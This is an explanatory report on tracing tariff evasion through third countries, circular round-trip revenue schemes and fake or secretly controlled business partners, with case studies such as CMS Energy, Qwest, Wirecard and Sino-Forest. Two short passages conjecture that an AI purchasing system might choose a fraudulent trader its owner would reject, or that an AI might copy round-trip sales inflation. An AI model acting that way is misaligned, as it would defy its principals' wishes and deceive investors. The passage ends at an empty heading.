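The United States put new tariffs on many Chinese goods in 2018 and raised them further in 2025. The gap between the two countries' mirror statistics reversed during this period. Peters reports in *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* that from 2010 to 2019, the United States recorded about 14 percent more imports from China than China recorded as exports to the United States. Since 2020, the United States has recorded about 3.5 percent less. Rogelberg (2026) puts the 2025 shortfall at $112 billion in *If your tariff was 0%, there's no need to commit fraud*.

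Tariff evasion probably explains a good part of this. ThePrint cites Federal Reserve research from Trump's first term that attributed nearly two-thirds of such gaps to it. But Peters also lists pandemic disruption, relocated production and measurement drift as possible causes of the change since 2020, and notes that mirror data alone cannot separate them.

Mirror statistics can also miss rerouting completely. Suppose a Chinese exporter declares Vietnam as the destination and Vietnam records the goods when they arrive, so the Chinese and Vietnamese records match. If a trader then relabels the goods and sends them to the United States as Vietnamese products, the Vietnamese and American records match too.

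In *Exports in Disguise*, Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues looked for rerouted goods by finding products that entered Vietnam from China and left for the United States in the same quarter. They took the smaller of the two amounts as the most that could have passed straight through. If Vietnam imported $5 million of lamps from China and exported $8 million of lamps to the United States, they would count $5 million as rerouted. They made this calculation for the whole country, then within each province, then within each firm.

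| Where the imports and exports must match | Share of exports to the US, 2018 | Share of exports to the US, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Same province | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Same firm | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The estimate for 2021 falls by a factor of ten from the first row to the last. In an earlier version of the study, Iyoha and colleagues (2025) reported slightly lower figures for that year (16.5, 6.5 and 1.7 percent) but the same pattern.

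The country-level estimate of rerouting is too high because it combines trade by unrelated businesses. In 2021, clothing makers in two Vietnamese provinces were the main users of one kind of Chinese wool yarn, while a Swiss-owned factory in a third province made most of the yarn that Vietnam sold to the United States. The country-level measure counts this as rerouting. The firm-level estimate is probably too low because it misses cases where one company imports the goods and a nearby partner relabels and exports them.

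Iyoha and colleagues prefer the province figure as a compromise. On that measure, rerouting accounts for 8.8 percent of the $52.8 billion growth in Vietnam's exports to the United States between 2018 and 2021, compared with 21.1 percent on the country measure. Value added within Vietnam accounts for 39.8 percent, and the rest is imported content from China and elsewhere. Nearly all the rerouting that the tariffs caused came from newly established firms, and more than half came from firms with Chinese or Hong Kong owners. A new Vietnamese supplier with a Chinese owner therefore deserves a closer look, but most of what Vietnam sells to the United States is not rerouted.

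Estimates for more recent years vary enormously. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a political document that defends the tariffs, collects several of them.

| Estimate by | Amount per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $40 billion | Rerouting inferred from product-level trade in 2023 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $34–90 billion | Products for which China lost US market share while a third country bought more from China and sold more to the US |
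| Commerce Department, narrow | $67 billion | The same product entering a region of Mexico, India or Vietnam from China and leaving for the US in the same quarter |
| Exiger, a supply-chain company | $51–100 billion | Shipments that match in product, timing and value, with a higher figure for the whole economy |
| Commerce Department, broad | $109 billion | The fall in US imports from China of products that other countries sold more of |
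| Altana, a supply-chain company | $303 billion | All routes through an intermediate facility, possibly including real manufacturing |

The White House describes the narrow Commerce figure as illegal transshipment. The method adapts the one used for Vietnam, but it matches regions rather than firms and does not test whether anyone lied about where the goods came from.

Researchers also disagree about why third countries are buying more from China. A Brookings analysis of data up to May 2025 inferred heavy transshipment, on the grounds that demand there was unlikely to have risen sharply. *Global trade redirection* (Le Roux and Spital, 2026), a European Central Bank study, instead attributes most of China's export growth to rising competitiveness, weak demand at home and closer regional supply chains. If this is right, much of the increase would have happened without the US tariffs.

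### What happens in the middle country

Goods or invoices can pass through a third country in several ways, and each calls for different records.

| Activity | What happens to the goods | Records that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Transshipment | They change ships, and perhaps labels, but not form | Bills of lading for both legs, container numbers, time spent in the port or warehouse |
| Light processing | Workers assemble, finish or pack nearly complete goods | Product codes of the imported parts, local costs, staff and equipment |
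| Relocated production | A factory makes them from parts or raw materials | Investment, payroll, production capacity, purchases of materials |
| Financial middleman | They travel directly from the original seller to the buyer | Invoices and payments, compared with the route on the bill of lading |

Transshipment is usually innocent. *Transshipment Hubs, Trade, and Supply Chains* (Do, Ganapati and colleagues, 2025) covers container shipments to the United States from 2008 to 2017. The average country of origin sent about 70 percent of its goods through a third country, or 40 to 45 percent when countries are weighted by their trade. These goods usually don't appear in that third country's trade statistics. A third-country port on a bill of lading is therefore no reason for suspicion. The offence is claiming a false origin to avoid a tariff.

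The boundary between light processing and manufacturing is partly a legal question. According to Fortune (2026), customs officials generally worry only when the intermediate stop adds little or no value, and many companies now do the final assembly of Chinese components in Vietnam or Mexico. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Evaluating the New White House “Great Transshipment Scam” Proposals* (2026) adds that a reasonable rule for assembling electronics would probably differ from one for clothing.

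Trade statisticians call it "merchanting" when a financial middleman buys goods from one foreign company and sells them to another without the goods entering the middleman's country. That country's customs data cannot show the arrangement, but a shipping manifest sometimes can. If the manifest lists the Hong Kong trading company as the shipper of the bicycle frames but the port of loading is still Kaohsiung, the frames probably still come from Taiwan and only the invoice passes through Hong Kong, though the frames could come from a different Taiwanese factory.

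### From two countries to one firm

Suppose the United States puts a tariff on bicycle frames from country X. Over the next year, the trade statistics change as follows:

- US imports of frames from X fall by $40 million.
- US imports of frames from Y rise by $35 million.
- Y's imports of frames from X rise by $33 million.

Y has replaced most of the trade that X lost, and X has found a new market in Y. The Council of Economic Advisers looks for this pattern. It fits a simple story in which traders in Y bought $33 million of frames from X, added a $2 million markup and sold them to American importers.

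But the same pattern has another explanation that fits equally well. Factories in Y used to sell $35 million of frames to local shops. After the tariff, they could get a better price in the United States, so they exported the frames, and the shops bought $33 million of replacements from X. No frame would then have travelled from X to the United States through Y, so the amount rerouted could be anything from zero to $33 million. Even the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Washington's $70 Billion in Lost Protection*, which supports tariffs, concedes that matching flows like these do not prove that specific goods were transshipped.

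The totals don't show what any one American importer did. One may have kept buying from X and paid the tariff, another may have found a real factory in Y, and a third may have switched to a trader. To find out what a particular company did, the analyst needs shipment records for both the company and its new supplier.

| Date | Record | Shipper | Recipient | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 10 | US manifest | Factory A in X | The importer | 200 cartons of frames, 2,400 kg |
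| May 4 | Y's import data | Factory A in X | Company B in Y | 200 cartons of frames, 2,400 kg |
| May 19 | US manifest | Company B in Y | The importer | 200 cartons of frames, 2,400 kg |

The matching quantities and the gap of only 15 days suggest that B is an intermediary for the importer's old supplier. Several such pairs would be much stronger evidence than one. If B had instead imported steel tubes and employed welders, it would more likely be a manufacturer.

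This check is only possible where someone sells the middle country's import records. Vietnam is a good case because Panjiva's data cover its imports and exports by sea, air and land and include each Vietnamese firm's tax number, which avoids most of the name matching. The US side is harder because redaction may have removed either company's name from the manifest.

Even a perfect match would not prove evasion. B may have declared that the frames came from X, in which case the importer would have paid the full tariff. The customs declaration would settle this, but it is not public.

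### Two customs cases

The Enforce and Protect Act gives CBP a procedure for investigating companies suspected of evading certain duties. CBP's first action under the law concerned Chinese wire hangers shipped through Malaysia. Panjiva's *Wire Hanger Enforcement First of Many Duty Evasion Actions by CBP* shows that China's share of US hanger imports had fallen from 34 to 8 percent since 2014, while Malaysia's had risen from 14 to 23 percent. This shift resembles the one in the invented case. An analyst could have used these figures to identify which product to examine, but not which importer.

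Iyoha and colleagues describe a 2021 case in which CBP determined that BGI Group, which does business as US Cabinet Depot, had evaded tariffs by getting its cabinets from a network of Chinese suppliers. All the firms involved operated in the Vietnamese province of Long An. Because several firms took part, a measure that required the same firm to import and export a product could have missed the evasion, while the province-level measure could have caught it.

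Investigators need evidence about particular companies to prove such a case. The White House recommends checking a supposed factory's capacity, equipment, labor and sources of materials. For a warehouse or trader, it recommends checking bills of lading, container routes, how long goods stayed there and invoices between related companies. Outsiders can usually get none of this evidence except some of the shipping records.

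### Ordinary reasons for a new intermediary

A company may add an intermediary because it needs credit. If the Taiwanese factory wants payment before shipping, a trader could pay the factory $100,000 for the frames and charge the bicycle company $103,000 two months later. A company short of cash might accept the higher price. A trader may also know which factories are reliable, or check the quality of their goods.

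A company may also want to save money through consolidation, as when a forwarder combined the 200 cartons of frames with other customers' goods. Countries can benefit in a similar way, according to Do and colleagues, because hubs give small exporters access to large ships that are cheap per unit of cargo.

Tariffs can make a new intermediary worthwhile without any fraud, for instance when a company hires a trader to find real factories in a country with lower tariffs. But a trader that lies about the origin of its goods may look like the best supplier to an AI purchasing system told only to minimize cost after tariffs. Choosing that trader would be drift if the owner would reject the arrangement on learning of it. This is conjecture, because these studies did not examine AI-run importers. A human buyer who cared only about price could make the same choice.

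Local law can also require a middleman or make one convenient. When Fisman and Wei did their research, Taiwan did not allow its companies to trade directly with China, so some sold through intermediaries in Hong Kong. In June 2026 a US executive order placed new restrictions on foreign companies that act as their own importers. Some may now hire an American importer, which would appear in the records as a new party even though the goods and the factory are the same.

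Comparing the firm with similar firms in the same period can show whether a tariff or law is the likely reason for a new intermediary. Other possible reasons, such as credit terms or small orders, are specific to one company and seldom public, so failing to find an explanation is only weak evidence that something is wrong.

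## Tracing money that returns to its source

A trading partner can also help a company inflate its sales. In a round-trip transaction, the money or goods return to where they started, so the company reports more sales than outside customers wanted. Suppose the bicycle company pays the Hong Kong trader $200,000 for "market research", and the trader spends it on bicycles that never leave the warehouse. The bicycle company's reported sales rise from $900,000 to $1.1 million, but no more bicycles have reached riders. Unlike a fictitious customer, the trader exists and the payments are real.

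### Round trips and honest two-way trade

Several ordinary practices also send money or goods in both directions:

- Reciprocity: two firms buy things they need from each other. The accountant who keeps the bicycle company's books may also buy a bicycle from it.
- Vendor financing: a seller lends money to a customer, or invests in it, so that the customer can afford the goods. If the customer fails, the seller loses both the money and the future sales.
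- Barter: firms exchange goods for goods. The bicycle company might give a magazine ten bicycles for a page of advertising.

The analyst separates these from round trips by asking whether value reached an independent party that wanted the goods. The accountant passes this test, but the Hong Kong trader does not. Barter may pass or fail. For example, if the magazine has no use for bicycles, the bicycle company has no use for advertising, and they value the swap at $50,000, both are inflating their sales.

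Accounting rules give dishonest companies a reason to disguise the return payment. Under ASC 606, the current US revenue standard, a payment to a customer generally reduces revenue unless the company gets a distinct good or service in exchange, such as market research.

Auditors use more specific tests. The SEC's enforcement order *CMS Energy Corp. and Terry Woolley* (2004) describes the conditions that the auditor of CMS Energy, a Michigan power company, gave it in October 2001 for recording the full revenue from two-way trades. Both parties had to bear the risk that the other would not pay or deliver, ownership of the goods had to pass to the buyer, and the parties had to pay each other in full instead of offsetting the amounts. An outsider can rarely check any of these conditions, and two dishonest firms could meet the last one by wiring the money both ways.

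### Finding a cycle in the records

The analyst builds a directed network in which each link points the way the money moved and has a date and a value. The network should include loans and investments as well as sales, because a customer may have paid for a purchase with money it received as financing.

The analyst next finds strongly connected groups, which are sets of firms that can all reach one another by following the arrows. A firm outside these groups cannot be part of a cycle. Standard algorithms find the groups quickly even in a national network. Within each group, the analyst lists the short cycles, perhaps those with up to four firms, and looks first at those with similar amounts and dates close together. Finally, the analyst compares the gross flow, the total the firms paid one another, with the net flow that remains after the payments offset.

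Suppose three firms make these payments in one week:

| Date | Payer | Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Cloud reseller | Marketing agency | Advertising | $34 million |
| March 4 | Marketing agency | Software company | Software licenses | $34 million |
| March 6 | Software company | Cloud reseller | Computing time | $32 million |

Together the three firms report $100 million in sales. The software company received $34 million and paid $32 million, so it gained $2 million. The agency broke even, and the reseller lost $2 million. If firm i receives r_i and pays p_i, the net transfer is ½ Σ |r_i − p_i|, here ½ × (2 + 0 + 2) = $2 million, or 2 percent of the gross flow. The reseller had $32 million of its $34 million back within four days, so the firms could soon repeat the payments.

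The deals behind these figures would be legitimate if the advertisements ran, the agency's staff used the software, and the software company needed the computing time. An analyst can use a low net flow to choose which deals to examine, but still needs to apply the test of substance to decide between the two explanations.

Harmless cycles are very common. For example, a power company may hire an accounting firm that buys electricity from it. If n firms have k suppliers each on average and links are placed at random, there are about n^L/L possible cycles of L firms. Each exists with probability (k/n)^L, so the expected number is about k^L/L. With 40 suppliers per firm, that gives 800 cycles of two firms, about 21,000 of three and 640,000 of four.

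Ng and colleagues report that 3 to 5 percent of links in real networks are two-way. At that rate, 100,000 firms with 4 million links would form 60,000 to 100,000 two-firm cycles instead of 800. Without an estimate of how many cycles are fraudulent, an analyst who finds one cannot tell how likely it is to involve fraud.

Tax offices have the best data for this search because they can see invoices from both sides. Mathews, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *An algorithmic approach to handle circular trading in commercial taxing system*, modeled dealers in the Indian state of Telangana as a directed network. They illustrated their algorithm on data about participants in a known circular trade. This test shows that the algorithm can be useful on a real case, but it cannot show how often the algorithm would flag honest dealers.

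The Indian dealers traded in circles to hide tax evasion, unlike companies that do it to impress investors. *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading in Goods and Services* (2022) describes dealers who sell goods to consumers without an invoice and collect the tax. Another dealer can then use a false invoice for those goods to claim a tax credit. The dealers hide this by adding layers of fake sales among themselves. The fake sales barely change their tax bills, because each dealer owes tax on sales minus a credit for tax on purchases. At a 10 percent rate, $1 million of fake sales adds $100,000 of tax, and $1 million of fake purchases cancels it. An investigator who finds the cycle still has to find the evasion it hides.

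### Energy traders' offsetting trades

CMS Energy's trading division wanted to rank among the 20 largest power traders, because its chief executive believed that some towns and cooperatives dealt only with prominent companies. In mid-2000 it ranked 56th. That July it agreed to sell 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity to another trader and simultaneously buy it back at the same price. The deal was about 1,000 times the size of a typical power trade. No electricity moved and neither side made a profit, but the division recorded $380 million in revenue and $380 million in expenses.

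The SEC found that round-trip trades inflated CMS's revenue by $1.0 billion in 2000 and by $4.2 billion in the first three quarters of 2001. The trades had no effect on net earnings, so outsiders could see revenue growing sharply without a matching rise in profit. CMS attributed the growth to "lower-margin" trading, although the round trips had no margin.

The trades were also visible in the division's choice of partners. In August 2001 a trade publication reported that about 90 percent of the division's power sales were to Reliant, a Houston energy company. By then the trader responsible had begun splitting the deals into smaller pieces, with different delivery regions and slightly different prices. A search for identical amounts would miss these deals, but the two companies' total purchases from each other would still nearly cancel out. The publicity worried the division, so it found a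 second partner for its round trips. An analyst who saw only the new name might have concluded that the division was becoming less dependent on Reliant.

On November 15, 2001, the division made two "massive" round-trip trades with its new partner, Dynegy, another Houston energy company, according to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 17744* (2002). The trades were so large that Dynegy had to override the volume limits on its own trading platform. When the press reported on them in May 2002, Dynegy said they had tested its platform and added nothing to its revenue or volume, according to CNN (2002). The SEC found that Dynegy had included them in its reported trading volume and its revenue for the first quarter of 2002. CMS also denied recording revenue from the trades, which may have been true of the November pair but was not true of the earlier ones.

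Reliant later removed $3.8 billion of revenue from its accounts for 1999 to 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reliant Settles SEC Trading Probe*. Both Reliant and CMS settled with the SEC without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

People arranged all these trades. CMS's chief accounting officer approved recording the first one in full, and the head of the trading division supplied the terms of another. An AI system trying to raise a company's sales ranking might find the same shortcut, but these cases provide no direct evidence of that.

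### Telecom capacity swaps

The energy trades left profits unchanged, but a swap of telecom capacity could raise them. Qwest, a US telecom company, sold irrevocable rights to use particular fibers or a set amount of capacity for a fixed period. When demand fell, it bought such rights from other companies that agreed to buy from Qwest in return, according to the SEC complaint described in Accounting Today's *Qwest Settles SEC Fraud Charges for $250M*.

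Suppose two carriers sell each other 20-year rights to network capacity for $50 million each. Each records $50 million of revenue immediately but spreads the cost of the rights it bought over 20 years, at $2.5 million a year. Before counting the cost of the capacity it gave up, each reports $47.5 million of extra profit in the first year, although neither has gained any cash. The swap might still be genuine, because a carrier with spare capacity in Denver could need a route to London.

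Qwest's accounting depended on documents that no outsider could see. The SEC accused executives of giving customers, or knowing that others had given them, secret side agreements that let them exchange the capacity they had bought for different capacity. Under accounting rules, this right would have prevented Qwest from recording the revenue immediately. The SEC (2008) also alleged that Qwest relied so heavily on one-time sales of capacity and equipment that managers and employees called the practice a "drug".

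Qwest agreed to pay a $250 million penalty. The SEC (2004) said Qwest had fraudulently recognized more than $3.8 billion in revenue, but that figure covers the whole scheme, so the swaps alone must have accounted for less.

### Builder.ai and VerSe

A more recent allegation involves Builder.ai, a London startup that sold AI-assisted software development, and VerSe Innovation, an Indian social-media company. The two companies routinely billed each other for roughly the same amounts between 2021 and 2024, according to documents described in Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025). People with knowledge of the practice said Builder.ai used it to inflate the sales figures it showed investors. They also said that in many cases neither company received any product or service for the payments, according to Telecomlive's *Builder.ai faked business with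 Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales*, which reprints part of the Bloomberg article.

VerSe's co-founder Umang Bedi called the allegation baseless and denied that his company had inflated its sales. Two companies that honestly buy from each other could produce similar bills, so the dispute depends on whether the companies delivered anything. Anonymous sources claim that they often did not, but even by that account some of the deals may have been real.

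Builder.ai also told lenders to expect $220 million of sales in 2024 but later reported about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). A bad forecast does not prove that any particular sale was circular. US prosecutors requested the company's accounting policies and customer list shortly before it collapsed, and its general counsel told employees to preserve documents, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025). Both companies were private, so an outsider could not have found the matching bills through the 10 percent rule.

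### Circular financing in the AI industry

Since 2025, AI chip makers have put money into their customers or guaranteed some of those customers' obligations. In *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, Zitron (2026) traces one loop. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, funds OpenAI. OpenAI rents Nvidia chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and CoreWeave. The cloud companies buy servers from Taiwanese manufacturers, which buy the chips from Nvidia.

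The companies have disclosed the main deals, and the chips exist and do work for customers. This makes the deals closer to vendor financing than to the energy trades of 2001. Their announced sizes can be misleading, though, as the history of Nvidia's support for OpenAI shows:

| Date | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, and OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | Letter of intent |
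| February 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the $100 billion "never a commitment" | Scaled back |
| July 2026 | Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center | Press reports |
| August 2026 | Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio | Signed |

The first three rows are based on The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) and Nvidia's own description of the partnership. The last row is based on *Nvidia takes on potential $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centre* (Nordqvist, 2026), which stresses that the $105 billion is a conditional maximum and that Nvidia is not paying it now.

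Nvidia's guarantee covers the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. In a simple version of such a guarantee, Nvidia might promise that a building will be worth at least $10 billion. If it turned out to be worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. A counterparty map should therefore show the guarantee as a possible payment with a ceiling, like the unused part of a government contract. In return, the Ohio campus will host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases to OpenAI, as Nvidia's finance chief explained in Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27*.

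AMD, a rival of Nvidia, agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of chips. It also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend on OpenAI's purchases and AMD's share price. This works like a discount paid in shares. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and counts Nvidia among its shareholders, and in September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others.

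Oracle mainly supplies OpenAI and buys chips. In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had contracted to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. Oracle has to pay for much of the equipment before that money arrives, and by November 2026 it was paying up to 8.65 percent interest to borrow $10 billion, according to Francis in *Is there an AI bubble?*, a website that maps the industry's deals.

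Critics worry more about what happens if demand disappoints than about fake sales. Francis quotes the International Monetary Fund's warning about "wrong-way risk", the risk that a supplier's investments in its customers lose value at the same time as its sales to them fall. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, compares Nvidia's vendor financing to a Jenga tower. Nvidia's customers also show signs of needing more help to pay. The investor Tunguz reports that the average time Nvidia waits for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

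Huang argued that the financing was not circular because Nvidia puts in a little and "a lot of money comes back". His distinction between gross and net flows is reasonable, since if Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that buys $50 billion of chips, at least $40 billion must have come from someone else. But that money could come from a lender that relies on Nvidia's guarantee, or from another supplier with its own reasons to keep the customer buying.

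Nvidia (2026) also told investors that every cloud company it serves is using its chips fully. If so, the chips pass the basic test of substance, since customers want the computing. But they might not want as much of it at a price that covered its full cost. Francis cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the AI market would have to reach $6 trillion a year by 2031 to sustain the construction, while today's uses would bring in $1.2 to $1.8 trillion.

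The size of Nvidia's stakes does not settle the argument. They were worth about $99 billion in July 2026, and Nvidia's revenue in the following quarter alone was $115.8 billion. The $99 billion is the value on Nvidia's books, and part of it may come from rising share prices rather than cash that its customers could spend on chips.

Many of the industry's human-run companies have openly made deals like these, so a cycle of payments between an AI company and its suppliers is weak evidence of drift.

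### Why filings seldom show the whole cycle

An outsider has to see every link to confirm a cycle. Two of the bicycle company's five links were visible in public records. If every link has the same 40 percent chance of appearing, the chance of seeing all three links in a three-firm cycle is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. For a four-firm cycle, it is 2.6 percent. These figures assume that links appear independently of one another, and a cycle among large listed companies would be easier to see.

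The links can also be spread across different kinds of documents. A sale may appear in a segment note without the customer's name, an investment in another note, and a guarantee in a separate filing. Even then, important terms may be missing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *The Circle at the Gate* that Nvidia blacked out the credit rating that would end its $105 billion guarantee. When CMS Energy corrected its revenue for 2001, its footnote left out the $4.2 billion involved and the fact that the trades had no economic substance.

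Many commitments do not count as debt, so the balance sheet is little help. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of these commitments at seven large technology companies. More than $1 trillion was in leases that had not yet begun, and the rest was in guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the service. These are maximum amounts, not discounted to present value, so they are not directly comparable with debt. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) adds that the joint ventures and special-purpose companies now financing data centers obscure who would have to pay if a project failed.

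An analyst can therefore usually trace only part of a cycle. A customer that is also a supplier, or that has received an investment from the seller, is a good place to begin, especially if sales are growing much faster than profit or cash. The analyst can then search the partner's filings, court records and the trade press for the missing payment. Until they find it, the map should show the cycle as incomplete.

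## Checking whether a business partner exists and is independent

In the round trip described above, the Hong Kong trader was a real company that made real payments. Some companies go further and report deals with a partner that does no business, or with one that their own managers secretly control (an undisclosed related party). An outsider who doubts a partner therefore needs to check both that it is a working business and that it is independent. Independence is harder to establish, because a secretly controlled company can have a real office and staff.

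### The checks, from cheapest to most expensive

Suppose the bicycle company reports selling 400 bicycles to the Hong Kong trader for $200,000. The first checks on the trader take minutes on a public website, but the last requires the trader's bank to cooperate.

| Check | What it can rule out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry and age | A company that nobody registered, or that is younger than its supposed purchases | The company may be an empty shell |
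| Address | An address that does not exist or belongs to an unrelated business | It may be only a mailing address |
| Officers and shared contacts | A claim that two firms have no directors or phone numbers in common | Relatives or hidden owners may connect them |
| Staff and premises | A claimed factory or warehouse that is not there | The staff may do no work for this customer |
| Capacity against claimed volume | More goods than the partner could handle | Smaller false sales would pass |
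| The partner's own filings | Sales that the partner's accounts contradict | Both firms may report the same false figure |
| Site visit | Empty premises | The company may have staged the visit |
| Bank confirmation | Money that is not in the account | The money may have come from the company itself |

The capacity check has to take time into account. A boxed bicycle takes up about a quarter of a cubic meter, so 400 of them need 100 cubic meters. If the trader's storeroom holds 40 cubic meters, it would have to fill and empty two and a half times a year, which is easy. If the bicycle company had reported 40,000 bicycles, the storeroom would have to fill and empty 250 times a year, about once every working day. That would be hard to believe unless the bicycles went straight to the trader's customers.

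The analyst should find the partner's phone number independently of the company, because a company that invents a customer can also supply someone to answer the phone. Auditors take the same precaution with banks by writing to them directly and having them reply directly to the auditor. Banks will not discuss an account with a stranger, so an analyst can make this check only with the account holder's consent or through legal powers.

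### Wirecard's payment processors

Wirecard, a large German payments company, said that three outside firms, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, processed card payments in Asia on its behalf. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported, based on internal documents, that these partners had brought in €541 million of revenue in 2016, which was just over half of Wirecard's total and accounted for 95 percent of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization.

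KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) quotes further figures from the newspaper that make the Dubai partner look implausibly profitable. Wirecard supposedly earned €173 million on the €4.2 billion of payments through this partner, or about 4 cents per euro. The same figures imply that the rest of its business earned roughly 0.2 cents per euro.

The newspaper also tried to contact 34 customers whose payments had supposedly gone through Dubai. Eight had shut down by the time their names appeared beside financial data for 2017, and 15 said they had never heard of the Dubai partner. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of customers, each containing hundreds of real merchants. KPMG's research suggested that seven of the eight companies might have closed or stopped trading. But Wirecard never gave KPMG the list matching the labels to actual customers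 for 2016 to 2018, so KPMG could not tell whether a closed company's name meant a fake customer or an outdated label.

Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019. KPMG investigated for almost six months, and many of its checks found no problems.

| Evidence | What KPMG found |
|---|---|
| Company registers | All three partners appeared, as did 32 of 33 customers on a list for 2019 |
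| Partners' accounts | Wirecard supplied audited accounts for two partners, and KPMG found the third's in public sources |
| Interviews | Representatives of two partners described the business much as others had |
| Payment data for December 2019 | More than 200 million records matched the partners' statements to within 0.017 percent |
| Letters from the trustee | The balances matched Wirecard's books |
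| Visit to a bank | A branch employee said the money was held for Wirecard |
| Bank statements for 2016–2018 | KPMG received none for about €1 billion of payments |

The partners were supposed to have paid this €1 billion into escrow accounts, where a trustee held it as security. The trustee's letters matched the books because Wirecard's accountants had copied the balances from those letters. The trustee ended its contract with Wirecard in late 2019 and, KPMG was told, stopped answering requests. KPMG could trace only €85 million of the partners' payments to bank statements, which came from Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary.

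KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenue existed, but Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, told investors that KPMG had found the allegations "not true, full stop", according to Busvine of Reuters. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) stated that the partner revenues had been verified to the standard of an ordinary annual audit. That standard was weaker than it may have sounded, because KPMG had already judged the same kinds of documents insufficient for a forensic investigation.

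On June 22, 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report Wirecard* by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. That was about 14 months after the first Financial Times article on the three partners. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later gave Munich Regional Court I the statements for the four accounts in question. According to the court's 2022 judgment, the accounts held about €1.5 million in total at the end of 2017, although the trustee had confirmed €327.5 million in just one of them. The court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void. It saw strong grounds to believe that the money had never existed to any significant extent, according to Wirecard's *Munich I Regional Court upholds action for annulment in full* (2022).

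A criminal court in Munich has been trying Braun and two others since December 2022. Braun says that the partner business was real and that others diverted its profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge said that no indications had emerged that the business existed, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. If it did not exist, the payment data and the statements that KPMG compared matched almost perfectly for business that never took place. The court has not yet given a verdict and plans to do so on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

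### The people behind the confirmation letters

A separate criminal case in Singapore has led to convictions over false letters about bank balances, which made the income from Wirecard's supposed customers look real. Between March 2016 and April 2018, R. Shanmugaratnam, a director of Citadelle Corporate Services, issued 13 letters that falsely said Citadelle held over €1.1 billion for Wirecard. The Singapore Police Force's *Two individuals convicted and sentenced for falsification of accounts* (2026) states that a court convicted him and a British businessman, James Henry O'Sullivan, on September 22, 2025, after a trial.

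On January 6, 2026, the court sentenced Shanmugaratnam to 10 years in prison on 13 counts of falsifying accounts. O'Sullivan received six and a half years on five counts of abetting him, according to The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026).

The case also shows the limits of searching for shared officers. A second Singapore company, Strategic Corporate Investments, also signed letters to Wirecard. Its sole director was Shanmugaratnam's brother, and its real owner was O'Sullivan, whose other companies were clients of Citadelle. The brother pleaded guilty in January 2024 to failing to use reasonable diligence. Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024) gives the brothers' names as "Thilagaratnam S/O Rajaratnam" and "R Shanmugaratnam". The names share no full word, so a program matching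 surnames would have missed the connection. A search for shared directors would also have missed it, and company registers often do not show the real owner.

### Sino-Forest's hidden control

At Sino-Forest, the main issue was whether its partners were independent. The Toronto-listed company traded timber in China, did much of its business through intermediaries, and reported about $1.9 billion of revenue for 2010. In June 2011 Muddy Waters, a short seller that stood to gain if the share price fell, publicly accused it of fraud. Sino-Forest denied this and had a committee of its directors investigate. The Ontario Securities Commission halted trading in the shares that August.

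In July 2017, the Ontario Securities Commission found in *Sino-Forest Corporation (Re)* that Sino-Forest had led investors to believe it was selling timber to independent customers, when the buyers were closely related to it, as Mondaq's *OSC holds that Sino-Forest engaged in deceitful or dishonest conduct* explains. A registry search could have confirmed that such a buyer existed without showing who controlled it.

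The commission's staff also alleged that Sino-Forest had used a deceitful process to document its deals. If so, asking the company for more paperwork would have helped little. The commission ruled that Sino-Forest and several executives had misled even its investigators, who had legal powers, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Sino-Forest defrauded investors and misled investigators, OSC rules* (2017). Four former executives appealed, and an Ontario court upheld the findings against them in June 2019, eight years after the public accusation, as the Ontario Securities Commission's *Court dismisses appeal by former Sino-Forest executives* (2019) reports.

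### Luckin Coffee's false sales

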